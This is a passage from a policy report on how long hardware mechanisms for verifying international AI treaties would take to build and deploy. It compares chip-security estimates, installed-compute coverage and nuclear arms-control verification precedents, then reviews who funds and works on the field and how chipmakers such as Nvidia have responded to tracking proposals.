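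Finished firmware also takes time to reach machines. AMD's fix for Mior, for example, was slow to arrive. A treaty should probably allow several months for distribution after a manufacturer signs an update.

Scher and Thiergart point out that a separate governance processor on the board can be much slower than the accelerator it monitors. Engineers could therefore build it from simpler parts, perhaps ones already on sale.

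Adding a second chip to the package follows the longer schedule if the accelerator has no spare connection for it, because adding a connection means changing the silicon.

### Eighteen months to four years

The best-known estimate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed putting a hardened security module on every data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. They estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months of serious work and at most four years.

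They expect this to go fairly quickly because AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features. They think firms could fill most of the gaps with moderate effort, and that the main difficulty is making chips that reveal or resist tampering. The summary doesn't break the estimate down into design stages.

Ansari attributes a second figure to the same report, a further four years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", but doesn't explain the basis for it. Together the two periods come to between five and a half and eight years, so if firms had started in January 2024, the chips would become widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032. Ansari warns that a few companies will keep control of advanced chip production for only about that long. If production spreads to more countries first, a treaty would need the cooperation of many more manufacturers.

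*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites the CNAS report for an estimate of four to eight years to develop fully tamper-proof chips, but the CNAS summary gives 18 months to four years for "tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing" together. The shorter range seems more believable for chips that only have to reveal tampering to an inspector, while the longer one seems a safer estimate for a lock that has to survive an open attack by a state.

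The article subtracts a year for progress since 2024, which its author calls very uncertain, and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres. It estimates 2032 to 2037 for tamper-proof chips, and 2029 to 2033 for retrofitted devices that inspectors check for tampering. Both ranges assume ample money and willing chipmakers. The article adds about a year if engineers wait for governments to write the rules.

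Governments may not need to wait for a treaty's rules before acting. CNAS notes that they could require the security features in new chips long before using them. Because the circuits have to be fixed years ahead, a general module with updatable firmware is probably a better choice than a circuit built around one treaty's FLOP limit. The firmware could enforce a limit that diplomats agreed on after the chip was made. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that lead times are too long for researchers to wait until a mechanism is needed before starting work on it.

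### What past features took

OpenTitan took six years to go from launch in 2019 to commercial production in 2025, which is a long time for a part much simpler than an accelerator. But no treaty depended on it, and a company in a hurry could probably have moved faster.

Caliptra took two years to go from its introduction in 2022 to a first full version in 2024, and that version was only a design. On the 42-month schedule, an accelerator whose architects adopted it at the end of 2024 would reach volume production in about autumn 2027, five years after Caliptra was introduced. Companies that worked from early drafts could get there much sooner.

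Nvidia's confidential computing is the closest precedent, because the company built it into the accelerator itself. The first version shipped with the H100 in 2023, but encryption across a whole rack came only with Rubin. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has only recently started shipping Rubin and had booked no sales of it by the end of July 2026. Extending encryption to the whole rack therefore took about three years, even though Nvidia had already solved the basic problem and had paying customers for the result. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many years of work came before 2023.

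All three cases took longer than 18 months, and none of the designs had to withstand attack by a state that owns the building housing the chips. The lower end of the CNAS estimate therefore looks optimistic for any feature that changes the accelerator's own circuits. The upper end is close to the time the 42-month schedule implies for a feature whose specification is ready.

### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

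Once chips with the feature are on sale, coverage can grow quickly, because companies are buying so many. Suppose installed computing power grows by a factor *g* a year, every new chip has the feature, and nobody retires an old one. Take the stock on the first day as 1. After *t* years the total is *g*ᵗ and the old chips still make up 1, so the covered share is

1 − *g*⁻ᵗ

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This figure covers new chips, while the formula needs the growth of the whole stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at about the same rate. Epoch's other figures are similar. Its November 2026 analysis found that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and Epoch also found that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

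| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (a sharp slowdown) | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.3 times (Nvidia's stock since 2019) | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 2.5 times (current sales) | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3 times (world stock in 2025) | 67% | 89% | 96% |

Nvidia's Hopper generation followed this curve fairly closely. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper made up 3 per cent of Nvidia's installed computing power in the first quarter of 2023, 49 per cent a year later and 77 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. With growth of 2.3 times a year, the formula gives 57 per cent after one year and 77 per cent after 21 months. The one-year figure is too high partly because customers were still installing older Ampere chips during 2023. The close match at 21 months is partly luck, since Epoch modelled these shares from Nvidia's revenue and a list of data centres that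 covers only about 20 per cent of spending.

Other generations may spread more slowly, because Hopper arrived during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch finds that Nvidia's new flagship chips generally make up most of its installed computing power within three years.

At this growth rate of 2.5 times a year, coverage would reach 97 per cent in the further four years that the CNAS estimate allows, which makes the estimate look cautious. Scher and Thiergart's lower figure, two years for both developing new chips and filling the stock with them, is too short. Even 84 per cent coverage takes two years after the first sale, which leaves no time for development unless owners scrap their old chips.

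The formula also holds only if every manufacturer takes part. If companies that make 80 per cent of new computing power add the feature, coverage after three years is 0.8 × 94, or 75 per cent, and it can never pass 80 per cent. Nvidia alone would not be enough, because according to Epoch, the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had as much computing power as 2 million H100s.

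A high coverage percentage can also mislead, because all the old chips still exist even when coverage reaches 94 per cent. Epoch counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips today. If they perform like H100s, a state would need to hide only 10,000 of them, or about one in 2,000, to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without verification mechanisms keeps growing while the mechanisms are being developed. At the current rate, the computing power of that stock multiplies by 2.5 each year, so if the feature first ships in three years, the chips without it will have almost 16 times as much computing power as they do today. A mediocre feature that ships in 2028 might therefore leave less computing power uncovered than an excellent one that ships in 2031, provided that firmware updates can later improve the mediocre one.

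### What a production freeze would do

Some treaties might freeze the number of chips to stop AI development from accelerating. Coverage depends on growth in that number, so under a freeze (*g* = 1) the formula gives zero coverage. New chips could then enter the stock only as replacements for old ones.

Replacement would start very slowly, because the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year and 60 per cent of its computing power would be less than a year old on the day of the freeze. If every chip lasts *L* years and is then replaced by an equally powerful one with the feature, the share of computing power with the feature after *t* years is *g*⁻⁽ᴸ⁻ᵗ⁾, where *g* is the annual growth factor before the freeze and *t* is at most *L*.

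| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze, growth of 2.5 times a year | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| Freeze, chips last 3 years | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Freeze, chips last 5 years | 3% | 16% | 100% |
| Freeze, chips last 9 years | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |

Chips of the same age fail at different times, so coverage would rise more smoothly than this. Epoch assumes an average life of five years and notes that estimates run from three to more than nine. The range comes from failure rates in two very different clusters, and many of those failures were probably repairable, so chips may well last longer. Owners who couldn't expand would also have a strong reason to keep old machines running.

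A treaty could speed this up by ordering owners to replace working chips. In the last year before the freeze, factories would have made 60 per cent of the stock's computing power, so at the same pace they could replace all of it in about 20 months. Replacing 20.2 million chips would cost about $630 billion at the earlier budget's figure of $31,000 of hardware per accelerator, far more than any of the verification equipment.

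A treaty that relies on new chips would therefore work better if it capped total installed computing power and let factories keep making chips. Owners could then buy a chip with the feature if they handed in an old one for destruction. If production stopped, coverage would depend entirely on firmware updates and devices added to existing machines.

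## How long arms-control verification tools took

Chipmakers' schedules cover the time needed to make a device, but two rival governments also have to accept its readings as evidence. Nuclear arms control has the longest record of how that happens. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on six layers of verification, counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that required verification.

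In the table, elapsed time runs from the political demand for a tool to its first use under an agreement, or from the start of research if the demand has no clear date.

| Tool | Political demand | Start of research | First working test | First use under an agreement | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela satellites | 1958 | 1959 | October 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| CORRTEX yield measurement | 1974 treaty; US pressure from 1983 | Early 1960s | Late 1970s; joint test in 1988 | Permitted from December 1990 | 16 years, or 7 from 1983 |
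| Test-ban monitoring network | 1996 treaty | 1976 | 1984 | None, though the network operates | 27 years by 2023 |
| New IAEA cameras | Replacement of old cameras | 2009 or earlier | By 2014 | By October 2014 | Over 5 years |
| Warhead checks (CIVET, TRIS, Trilateral Initiative) | 1996 | 1967 | 1990s | Never | Talks ended after 6 years |
| UK–Norway Initiative | No treaty planned | 2008 or earlier | December 2008 exercise | None by 2022 | At least 14 years |
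| Zero-knowledge warhead check | No treaty planned | 2014 | 2016 | None | 12 years so far |

### Vela

*VELA* (1993) traces the Vela satellites to the 1958 Geneva talks on a test ban. The US military opened a programme office in 1959, and the Air Force launched the first pair of satellites on 17 October 1963, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Commemorates 50th Anniversary of First Vela Launch*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, had taken effect a week earlier.

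Physicists already knew which X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons to look for, so how long development took depended on the engineering. Sandia National Laboratories describes the task as shrinking rooms full of equipment to a few hundred pounds and making it survive in space. The logic system on each satellite had more than 23,000 components, according to Sandia Lab News.

The United States could move this fast partly because it didn't need Soviet consent. It built the satellites itself, and only the US government had to trust the readings, which made them less useful for convincing anyone else. In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a flash that may have been a nuclear test, and Baker still describes the evidence as mixed.

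### CORRTEX and the joint experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from tremors recorded outside the Soviet Union. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) gives the official uncertainty as a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons. Earlier administrations considered this good enough, but from 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for on-site measurement, preferably with a technique called CORRTEX.

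CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, while equipment at the surface sends pulses down it and times the echoes from the crushed end. This shows how far the wave has travelled at each moment, and a bigger bomb drives a faster wave. For some kinds of rock, a simple formula links the two:

*R* = 6.29 × *t*⁰·⁴⁷⁵ × *W*⁰·¹⁷⁵

Here *R* is the distance in metres, *t* the time in milliseconds and *W* the yield in kilotons. After 1.2 milliseconds, the wave from a 150-kiloton explosion has travelled about 16.5 metres, and the wave from a 300-kiloton explosion about 18.6 metres. Since doubling the yield adds only about two metres to the distance, a one-metre error in the cable's position shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Inspectors therefore needed a surveyed hole within about 10 metres of a rival's bomb, and they had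 to study the surrounding rock.

US engineers had measured shock waves with crushed cables since the early 1960s and developed CORRTEX in the late 1970s, years before Reagan's government demanded it. The Soviet Union preferred distant seismographs. In 1987 its officials agreed to reconsider if someone could demonstrate a method that didn't reveal how the bombs worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

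The two countries tried this in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each measured an explosion at the other's test site. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), the experiment led to ratification in December 1990. Once Moscow had agreed to reconsider, going from a mature instrument to a treaty in force took about three years.

By then there were few nuclear tests left to measure. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium on testing in October 1991, and the US Congress mandated one the following year (Kimball 2024, *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*).

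### A network without a treaty in force

In the 1980s both governments thought a complete test ban was unverifiable, according to an interview in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. But seismologists from many countries had been designing a shared monitoring network since 1976, and they ran a first worldwide trial in 1984.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 called for construction of its monitoring network to begin early, so that it would be ready when the treaty took effect. The treaty had still not taken effect when Baker wrote in 2023, but the network, planned at about 300 stations, has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Verification costs roughly $100 million a year.

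Governments could build this much because any state can host sensors on its own land before the treaty enters into force, but the treaty's on-site inspections can't start until it does. The scientific and engineering work took decades, but politics still holds back the rest of the system.

### Replacing 1,200 cameras

The IAEA didn't need a new treaty to replace its cameras in nuclear facilities, because it already had the right to install them. Developing the new model still took more than five years. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (Hadfi, 2014) reported that the new cameras were in use in the field and that replacing more than 1,200 old ones would take another four or five years.

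Several parties had to be able to trust the cameras, so independent assessors checked the suppliers, and the design let states and different inspectorates review the same data securely. Old wiring and other outdated infrastructure at the sites also complicated the work. The whole replacement would have taken at least nine years, even though the cameras are much simpler than a device that checks AI training.

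### Warhead checks that nobody adopted

To confirm that a container holds a real warhead, inspectors have to measure radiation that could reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier protects the design by processing the measurement in a sealed computer that shows only a yes or no, often as a green or red light. The host must trust that nothing else gets out, and the inspector must trust that the host hasn't rigged the result. An auditing environment for AI would have the same two problems.

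The United States held an exercise on inspecting warhead dismantlement in 1967. In the 1990s Brookhaven National Laboratory developed CIVET, an information barrier for gamma-ray measurements, and Sandia followed around 2000 with a similar system called TRIS. Both can compare an object's gamma rays with a stored template from a genuine warhead, but no treaty has used either.

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how inspectors could check material from weapons programmes without learning secrets. They produced a model agreement and a technical framework, but by the time the framework was complete, the political will to use it had gone.

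Britain and Norway then took up the problem as a research project. Hoibraten (2011) calls it the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their first exercise, in December 2008, rehearsed how a host could let inspectors into sensitive buildings. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that work on the information barrier continued from 2010 to 2015. Meanwhile, Britain and the United States held workshops on authenticating equipment, which means confirming that it does only what its designers claim. The Department of Energy (2017) lists one in 2009 and another in 2014.

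In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge check that uses a neutron beam and avoids collecting secret design information. The host secretly preloads each detector so that a genuine warhead would bring its count to the same total, such as 1,000. If 300 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at one point, the host preloads the detector there with 700 counts. The inspector then sees a uniform picture and learns nothing about the design, while a fake leaves visible differences. To stop the host from preloading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. Researchers demonstrated the principle on metal cubes in 2016.

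Physics seems to have been the smallest obstacle in most of this work. Measuring gamma rays was routine, but neither side could easily trust a sealed box that the other might have altered. Also, no government was about to sign a treaty that required such a box.

### Baker's lessons for AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic. In each of three groups of agreements (non-proliferation, US–Soviet arms limits and test bans), the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, though weaker earlier systems did fail. Before 1991, Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and this persuaded governments to give inspectors wider powers.

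Baker concludes that two preparations would make most of the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty no harder than those nuclear negotiators managed. The first is for researchers to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets. The second is for states to start with a limited system that they can easily extend. In nuclear arms control, the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

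This doesn't show that AI verification could be ready soon. The first preparation makes up most of the remaining engineering. Baker also counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear system overcame one at least as great, but an AI treaty might have to overcome all of them at once. The good record covers only systems that governments adopted, so it leaves out failures like the Trilateral Initiative. The strongest systems were also tested rather lightly, because few states seriously tried to cheat them.

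### The forecasts against the record

The optimists in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief expected verification hardware to reach production at scale in two years. That would be faster than any tool in the table, including the Vela satellites, which the US could launch without other countries' permission.

Harack and colleagues' estimate of about five years is easier to defend. It matches the time taken by Vela and the development of the IAEA cameras, though in both cases the people building the tool already had the right to use it. A network tap in a rival's data centre is more like CORRTEX, because both need the other side's permission. CORRTEX already worked, but joint testing and negotiation still took three years. If engineers need two to five years to build a comparable AI device and governments need another three to accept it, the total is five to eight years.

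The two stages could overlap. A joint experiment on an early prototype would show what each side objects to while engineers can still change the design. Seven cases are a small sample, and the development times depend on what counts as the start. CORRTEX, for example, took 16 years from the treaty, seven from the US demand and three from the Soviet change of position.

### Where the comparison breaks down

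AI verification has some advantages over earlier arms-control work. Every full test of CORRTEX required a nuclear explosion, and drilling the hole for the bomb typically took eight to ten weeks, whereas a red team can attack a network tap on a rented server every day. Many of the parts needed for AI verification are already on sale, but the Vela engineers had to make much of their equipment small and tough enough for space. Researchers can practise on openly published AI models, while Britain couldn't show Norway a real warhead design without breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

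On the other hand, AI hardware keeps changing. The way granite transmits a shock wave has not changed since 1974, but Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years. At that rate, it would introduce three to seven in the seven years it took to get from the US demand to the treaty's entry into force. Nuclear inspectors have a milder form of this problem. In 2014 they met American specialists to discuss how to keep instrument software working as its surroundings change, according to NNSA's *US/IAEA Workshop on Software Sustainability for Safeguards Instrumentation*. A tap at the edge of a data centre, where the cables are fairly standard, would probably stay usable longer than a mechanism built into one generation of accelerator.

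Software also makes secrets harder to protect. Inspectors checking a warhead need to answer one question about one physical object, and a green light can show the answer. Under an AI treaty, they might need to know how much computing a training run used, what data went into it and what the finished model can do. Each question needs its own test and its own limit on what the answer may reveal. Baker points out that nuclear inspectors never had to judge compliance from source code or AI models, and that AI leaves no obvious equivalent of the uranium particles that can expose a secret enrichment plant.

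The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to measuring power use or link speed than to checking training data, because power use and link speed depend less on what the software is doing. A first joint experiment could measure both on one rack in each country, running no secret models.

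## Who is doing the work and who pays

A joint experiment would need engineers in both countries, but very few people anywhere work on AI verification. In August 2026, Tom Milton, who runs the hardware firm Amodo Design, estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full time, on fewer than a dozen projects. He also thinks all technical work on verifying international AI agreements has cost less than £15 million so far, and perhaps as little as £5 million. Milton is an interested party, since he asks the British government to fund such work and acknowledges that Amodo would benefit.

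The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that barely 50 people work in the field, and calls that figure optimistic. This is compatible with Milton's count, which covers only full-time engineers, because IFP's presumably includes people who write designs and policy papers.

Attendance at meetings gives similar numbers. The Future of Life Institute initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley that drew about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and non-profits, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, but the workshop also covered confidential testing of AI models and assurance for business customers, so many attendees may never have worked on treaties.

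### What each group has delivered

The table leaves out plans and unfinished pilots.

| Task | Organisation | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|
| System design | RAND | A survey of six layers of verification |
| System design | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | A report on neutral data centres; a specification and simulation of the edge gateway |
| System design | MIRI's technical governance team | A draft design for a complete retrofit system; a cost estimate for shielding racks |
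| Engineering | Amodo Design | Memory-wipe tests; prototypes of a network tap and of a speed limit for trays of accelerators |
| Engineering | Lucid Computing | A test cabinet in a commercial data centre |
| Policy and convening | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Proposals and cost estimates for locating chips by signal delay |
| Policy and convening | Future of Life Institute | The Berkeley workshop; grants; demonstration software built with Mithril Security |

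Most of this is paper. The designers have described whole systems, while the engineers have built and tested single parts.

Some of the papers also share authors, so agreement between them may not be independent. Onni Aarne helped write the CNAS report on governable chips, two reports on FlexHEG, and the paper by Harack and colleagues. Aaron Scher also helped write the Harack paper, and he wrote one of the readiness assessments with Thiergart.

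Lucid Computing's testbed is at an early stage, although Amodo Design describes it as already operating. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* calls the project a kick-off and asks readers which claims to attack first. The plan covers 16 H100s and 18 months, and the announcement reports no test results. Lucid also offers researchers free access to its cabinet in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* doesn't guarantee any GPUs in the cabinet, so for now the cabinet suits work on cables, power and access controls better than work on accelerators.

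### Private money

Donors have paid for much of this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Longterm Wiki, which copies grant lists, shows one more grant from Tallinn. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited applications for work on a wider range of devices, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund held a general grant round in 2026.

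| Funder | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $4.1 million | Recommended grants | FlexHEG research |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the same fund, 2024 | $0.5 million | Listed grant | A FlexHEG prototype by Saturn Data |
| Longview Philanthropy, 2025 | $2–10 million | Call for proposals, now closed | Hardware mechanisms of several kinds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main track, 2026 | $10–20 million | Call for proposals, now closed | General; not reserved for verification |

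If Longview awarded what it expected to, the first three rows total between $6.6 million and $14.6 million. At $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly £5 million to £11 million, close to Milton's estimate for the whole field. The comparison is rough because some of Longview's money may have gone to export controls, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some of its recommended grants might fall through.

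About three-quarters of the $4.1 million was for three companies. Earendil was to receive $1.34 million for two projects, Amodo $1.23 million, and TamperSec, which develops enclosures, $461,000. Nearly all the rest was for universities, led by the University of Southern California with $512,000.

The round was meant to show that FlexHEG could work, but as of April 2026 Ansari had found no fabricated version. Amodo's grant was for general support, so the company could spend it on other things. Amodo's best-documented results are on memory wipes and devices outside the chip.

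Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* reflected the same move towards retrofits by giving priority to mechanisms that could be ready in one to five years through new firmware or equipment added to existing chips. However, it also raised the possibility of a seed grant of $2 million to $10 million for a new organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years.

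Outsiders can't easily tell what came of the call. Longview Philanthropy says it directed more than $50 million in 2025 across all its causes and helped start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms, but it sends reports on its private funds only to donors. Its *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months and offers its list of grants to people considering gifts of over $100,000. Funders and researchers overlap in this field. The fund's contact, Aidan O'Gara, is also the lead author of the 2025 survey of hardware mechanisms.

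These sums are small for hardware. IFP says a rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million, so one rack could have used up most of the 2024 round. By Milton's figures, no single design has received the tens of millions of dollars that the optimists in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief assumed, so nobody has tested their two-year forecast.

### Government money

Harack reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the non-profit OpenMined and the AI company Anthropic on a demonstration in which each party had data it wanted to hide from the others. They inspected the code together and then ran it on the private data. An auditing environment would need the same procedure, but these parties were cooperating and had no reason to attack each other's machines.

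Britain also has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. The director of its Safeguarded AI programme, Nora Ammann, has worked on hardware guarantees, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, but the programme's thesis, by Ammann (2026), is about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software or a design is correct. That could help engineers check the code inside a network tap, but the programme wouldn't pay for building the tap.

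In the United States, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the government's AI testing body) have set up a joint forum. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) says the forum will work on national-security problems that companies neglect because they offer no quick profit. Treaty verification fits that description, but IFP still recommends that DARPA and the NSF create programmes for it, which suggests that the forum doesn't meet the need.

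Lucid's red team also gets some public funding indirectly. Lucid says a government-funded research institute in Europe hosts the testbed and runs the attacks, but doesn't name the institute or the government. The institute also runs computer clusters for domestic workloads, so its public funding doesn't show that any government has set money aside for treaty verification.

### After the July letter

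On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

The letter drew more attention to verification and prompted several detailed proposals. Milton suggests that AISI start a verification team, make early grants and host joint experiments, and argues that even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. IFP wants CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would draw up a timetable, fund engineers and arrange access to hardware. IFP also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, only part of which would go to verification.

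All these sums are requests. The funding in IFP's report that is closest to being available is the $1.5 billion that the NSF has allocated over ten years to X-Labs, its programme for research that universities and companies can't easily do. IFP points out that the NSF could spend some of this on verification without asking Congress for more, though verification projects would have to compete with those from every other field.

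Prizes would be a cheaper way to start. ZPrize, an industry-funded competition, paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, and 150 times in one category. IFP suggests similar prizes for proofs of AI workloads, as well as a larger contest in which each team receives a small cluster and signs a mock agreement. Teams would win money for breaking the agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken it. The contest would produce much better evidence than a developer's own demonstration, but IFP concedes that it could not match an attack by a national intelligence service.

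IFP's plan needs the US government to take part, because rival AI companies might not cooperate without it and officials know which claims a treaty would need to check. IFP acknowledges in a footnote that other governments may trust the result less, but thinks the urgency probably makes a fast start more important than foreign support. CORRTEX gives some reason to doubt this, since it took three years to win Soviet acceptance even though it already worked. If the Chinese government doesn't examine the hardware until it is finished, the United States may lose much of the time it saved by working alone.

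The Berkeley participants disagreed about whether having verification ready would change leaders' decisions. Some thought it would, because people who favour racing ahead despite the danger mostly argue that rivals can't be trusted to slow down. Others replied that governments currently see more to gain than to lose from faster AI, and that better verification tools alone won't change that. Even if the second group is right, there is a case for funding the hardware now, because it would take years to develop and political opinion could change within weeks of a serious accident.

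### Researchers in China

The workshop also considered when and how to involve Chinese researchers. Participants concluded that mainland China had a young but growing AI safety community, but that its treaty verification community was "essentially nonexistent". They noticed that China's leading AI companies mostly didn't express serious concern about the risks, but couldn't tell whether the companies disagreed or were just being careful in public.

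The people who made this judgement were in California and probably couldn't have seen any work inside Chinese state laboratories. Some openly published Chinese work is useful to verifiers. For example, DeepSeek's software makes AI workloads easier to repeat exactly, although the company didn't write it for inspectors.

The lack of Chinese specialists would slow a treaty even if American and British engineers solved every technical problem. China would need its own people to inspect a tap for backdoors and to build its trusted cluster in a shared auditing environment. IFP suggests using the September 2026 US–China dialogue on AI risks to discuss which technologies the two states would accept and whether they or a third party should do the checking. It also wants the international network of AI institutes, whose ten members include the United States and Britain but not China, to work with its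 Chinese counterpart.

### Tasks without an owner

IFP says that no organisation has a mandate to make sure verification technology is ready if governments need it soon. Participants at the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on a first system to build, with devices outside the chip and a sealed cluster for checking, but a workshop can't assign the work or pay for it.

Amodo's own progress review gives a more detailed picture. According to Lucid, Amodo grades four pieces of work as not on track:

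- securing the machines that rerun declared work
- making sure that taps are installed correctly
- physical security and audits
- reporting the results of verification

Red-teaming of recomputation had not started. Lucid intends to do some of this work in its testbed, but it would use two servers, and it describes scaling from there to 100,000 accelerators as unsolved.

Only governments can do some of the work. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one kind of claim. For instance, a tap that proves a site only answers users' questions may not help check training data. Governments would also have to supply attackers as skilled as a rival state's, and their intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared data centres.

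The most expensive task that no one has taken on is building a complete data centre for verification. IFP wants its proposed consortium to coordinate this work. No price for such a data centre exists, but RAND has estimated that a small one designed to protect AI models from theft would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. IFP advises against using one building for both purposes, because a thief could get data out through the devices that let a verifier inspect the facility.

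## What chipmakers say and what would move them

Several of the tasks that no one is responsible for need the chipmakers' help. Outsiders can build network taps and power meters without permission, but only Nvidia can sign new firmware for its accelerators or add circuits to the next generation. It has a reason to make these changes if customers pay for them, if they open a foreign market, or if a law requires them.

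### Features that pay for themselves

Confidential computing helps chipmakers sell accelerators to customers who would otherwise keep their data off rented machines, and fleet monitoring helps owners find faulty chips. Chipmakers have also restricted how people use their products when this suited their business, as with Intel's On Demand licences and the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021 so that more of them would reach gamers.

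Access to export markets can be worth even more. When Washington extended its export controls to chips it had previously allowed, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion and AMD $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. A feature that persuaded officials to relax such controls could therefore earn chipmakers far more than it cost them. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft of the US bill that would require location checks, suggests that secure chips could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries.

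Location checks cost very little to build. IAPS's upper estimate for location software is $1 million, which would buy about 22 of Nvidia's GB300 processors at roughly $45,000 each. That price is based on Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which cites Bloomberg in valuing a shipment of 17,544 of the processors at about $787 million.

The bigger commercial risk is lost sales. Nvidia earns money from a chip even if a later owner smuggles it, and foreign governments may avoid chips that send data to the US government. Location data would also make it harder for a chipmaker to claim it didn't know where its chips had gone, which could expose it to penalties.

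Features that restrict use are even riskier. In an earlier example, a group of 256 accelerators earned $100,000 a day. At that rate, a faulty licence system that stopped 100,000 accelerators for a day would cost their operator about $39 million, which it would probably want the chipmaker to pay. Buyers might also refuse such chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in December 2025 that the company couldn't sell degraded chips to China because "they won't accept that" (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He was talking about performance, but a buyer has at least as much reason to reject a chip that a foreign government can switch off.

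A treaty that capped training might also lead AI companies to buy fewer accelerators, and no security feature would offset those lost sales.

### How Nvidia's position changed

In spring 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them, according to *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, a Reuters report in the Bangkok Post. According to Freedom Bunker, former congressional staff later told Semafor that Nvidia had privately told Congress in 2025 that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that the result would be easy to fool.

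That summer the Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. The American tracking bill had probably fuelled their concern, according to Transformer. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. In August its chief security officer wrote that building them in "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

This is a serious argument against kill switches, since anyone who stole the controlling key could shut down every chip it controlled. But as Transformer points out, a location check based on signal delay needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Nvidia treated location checks and kill switches as one issue because both could make foreign customers trust it less.

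In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software, an optional tool now called Fleet Intelligence. According to Infobae, Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. In October 2026 the company still described the known diversion of controlled American products as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

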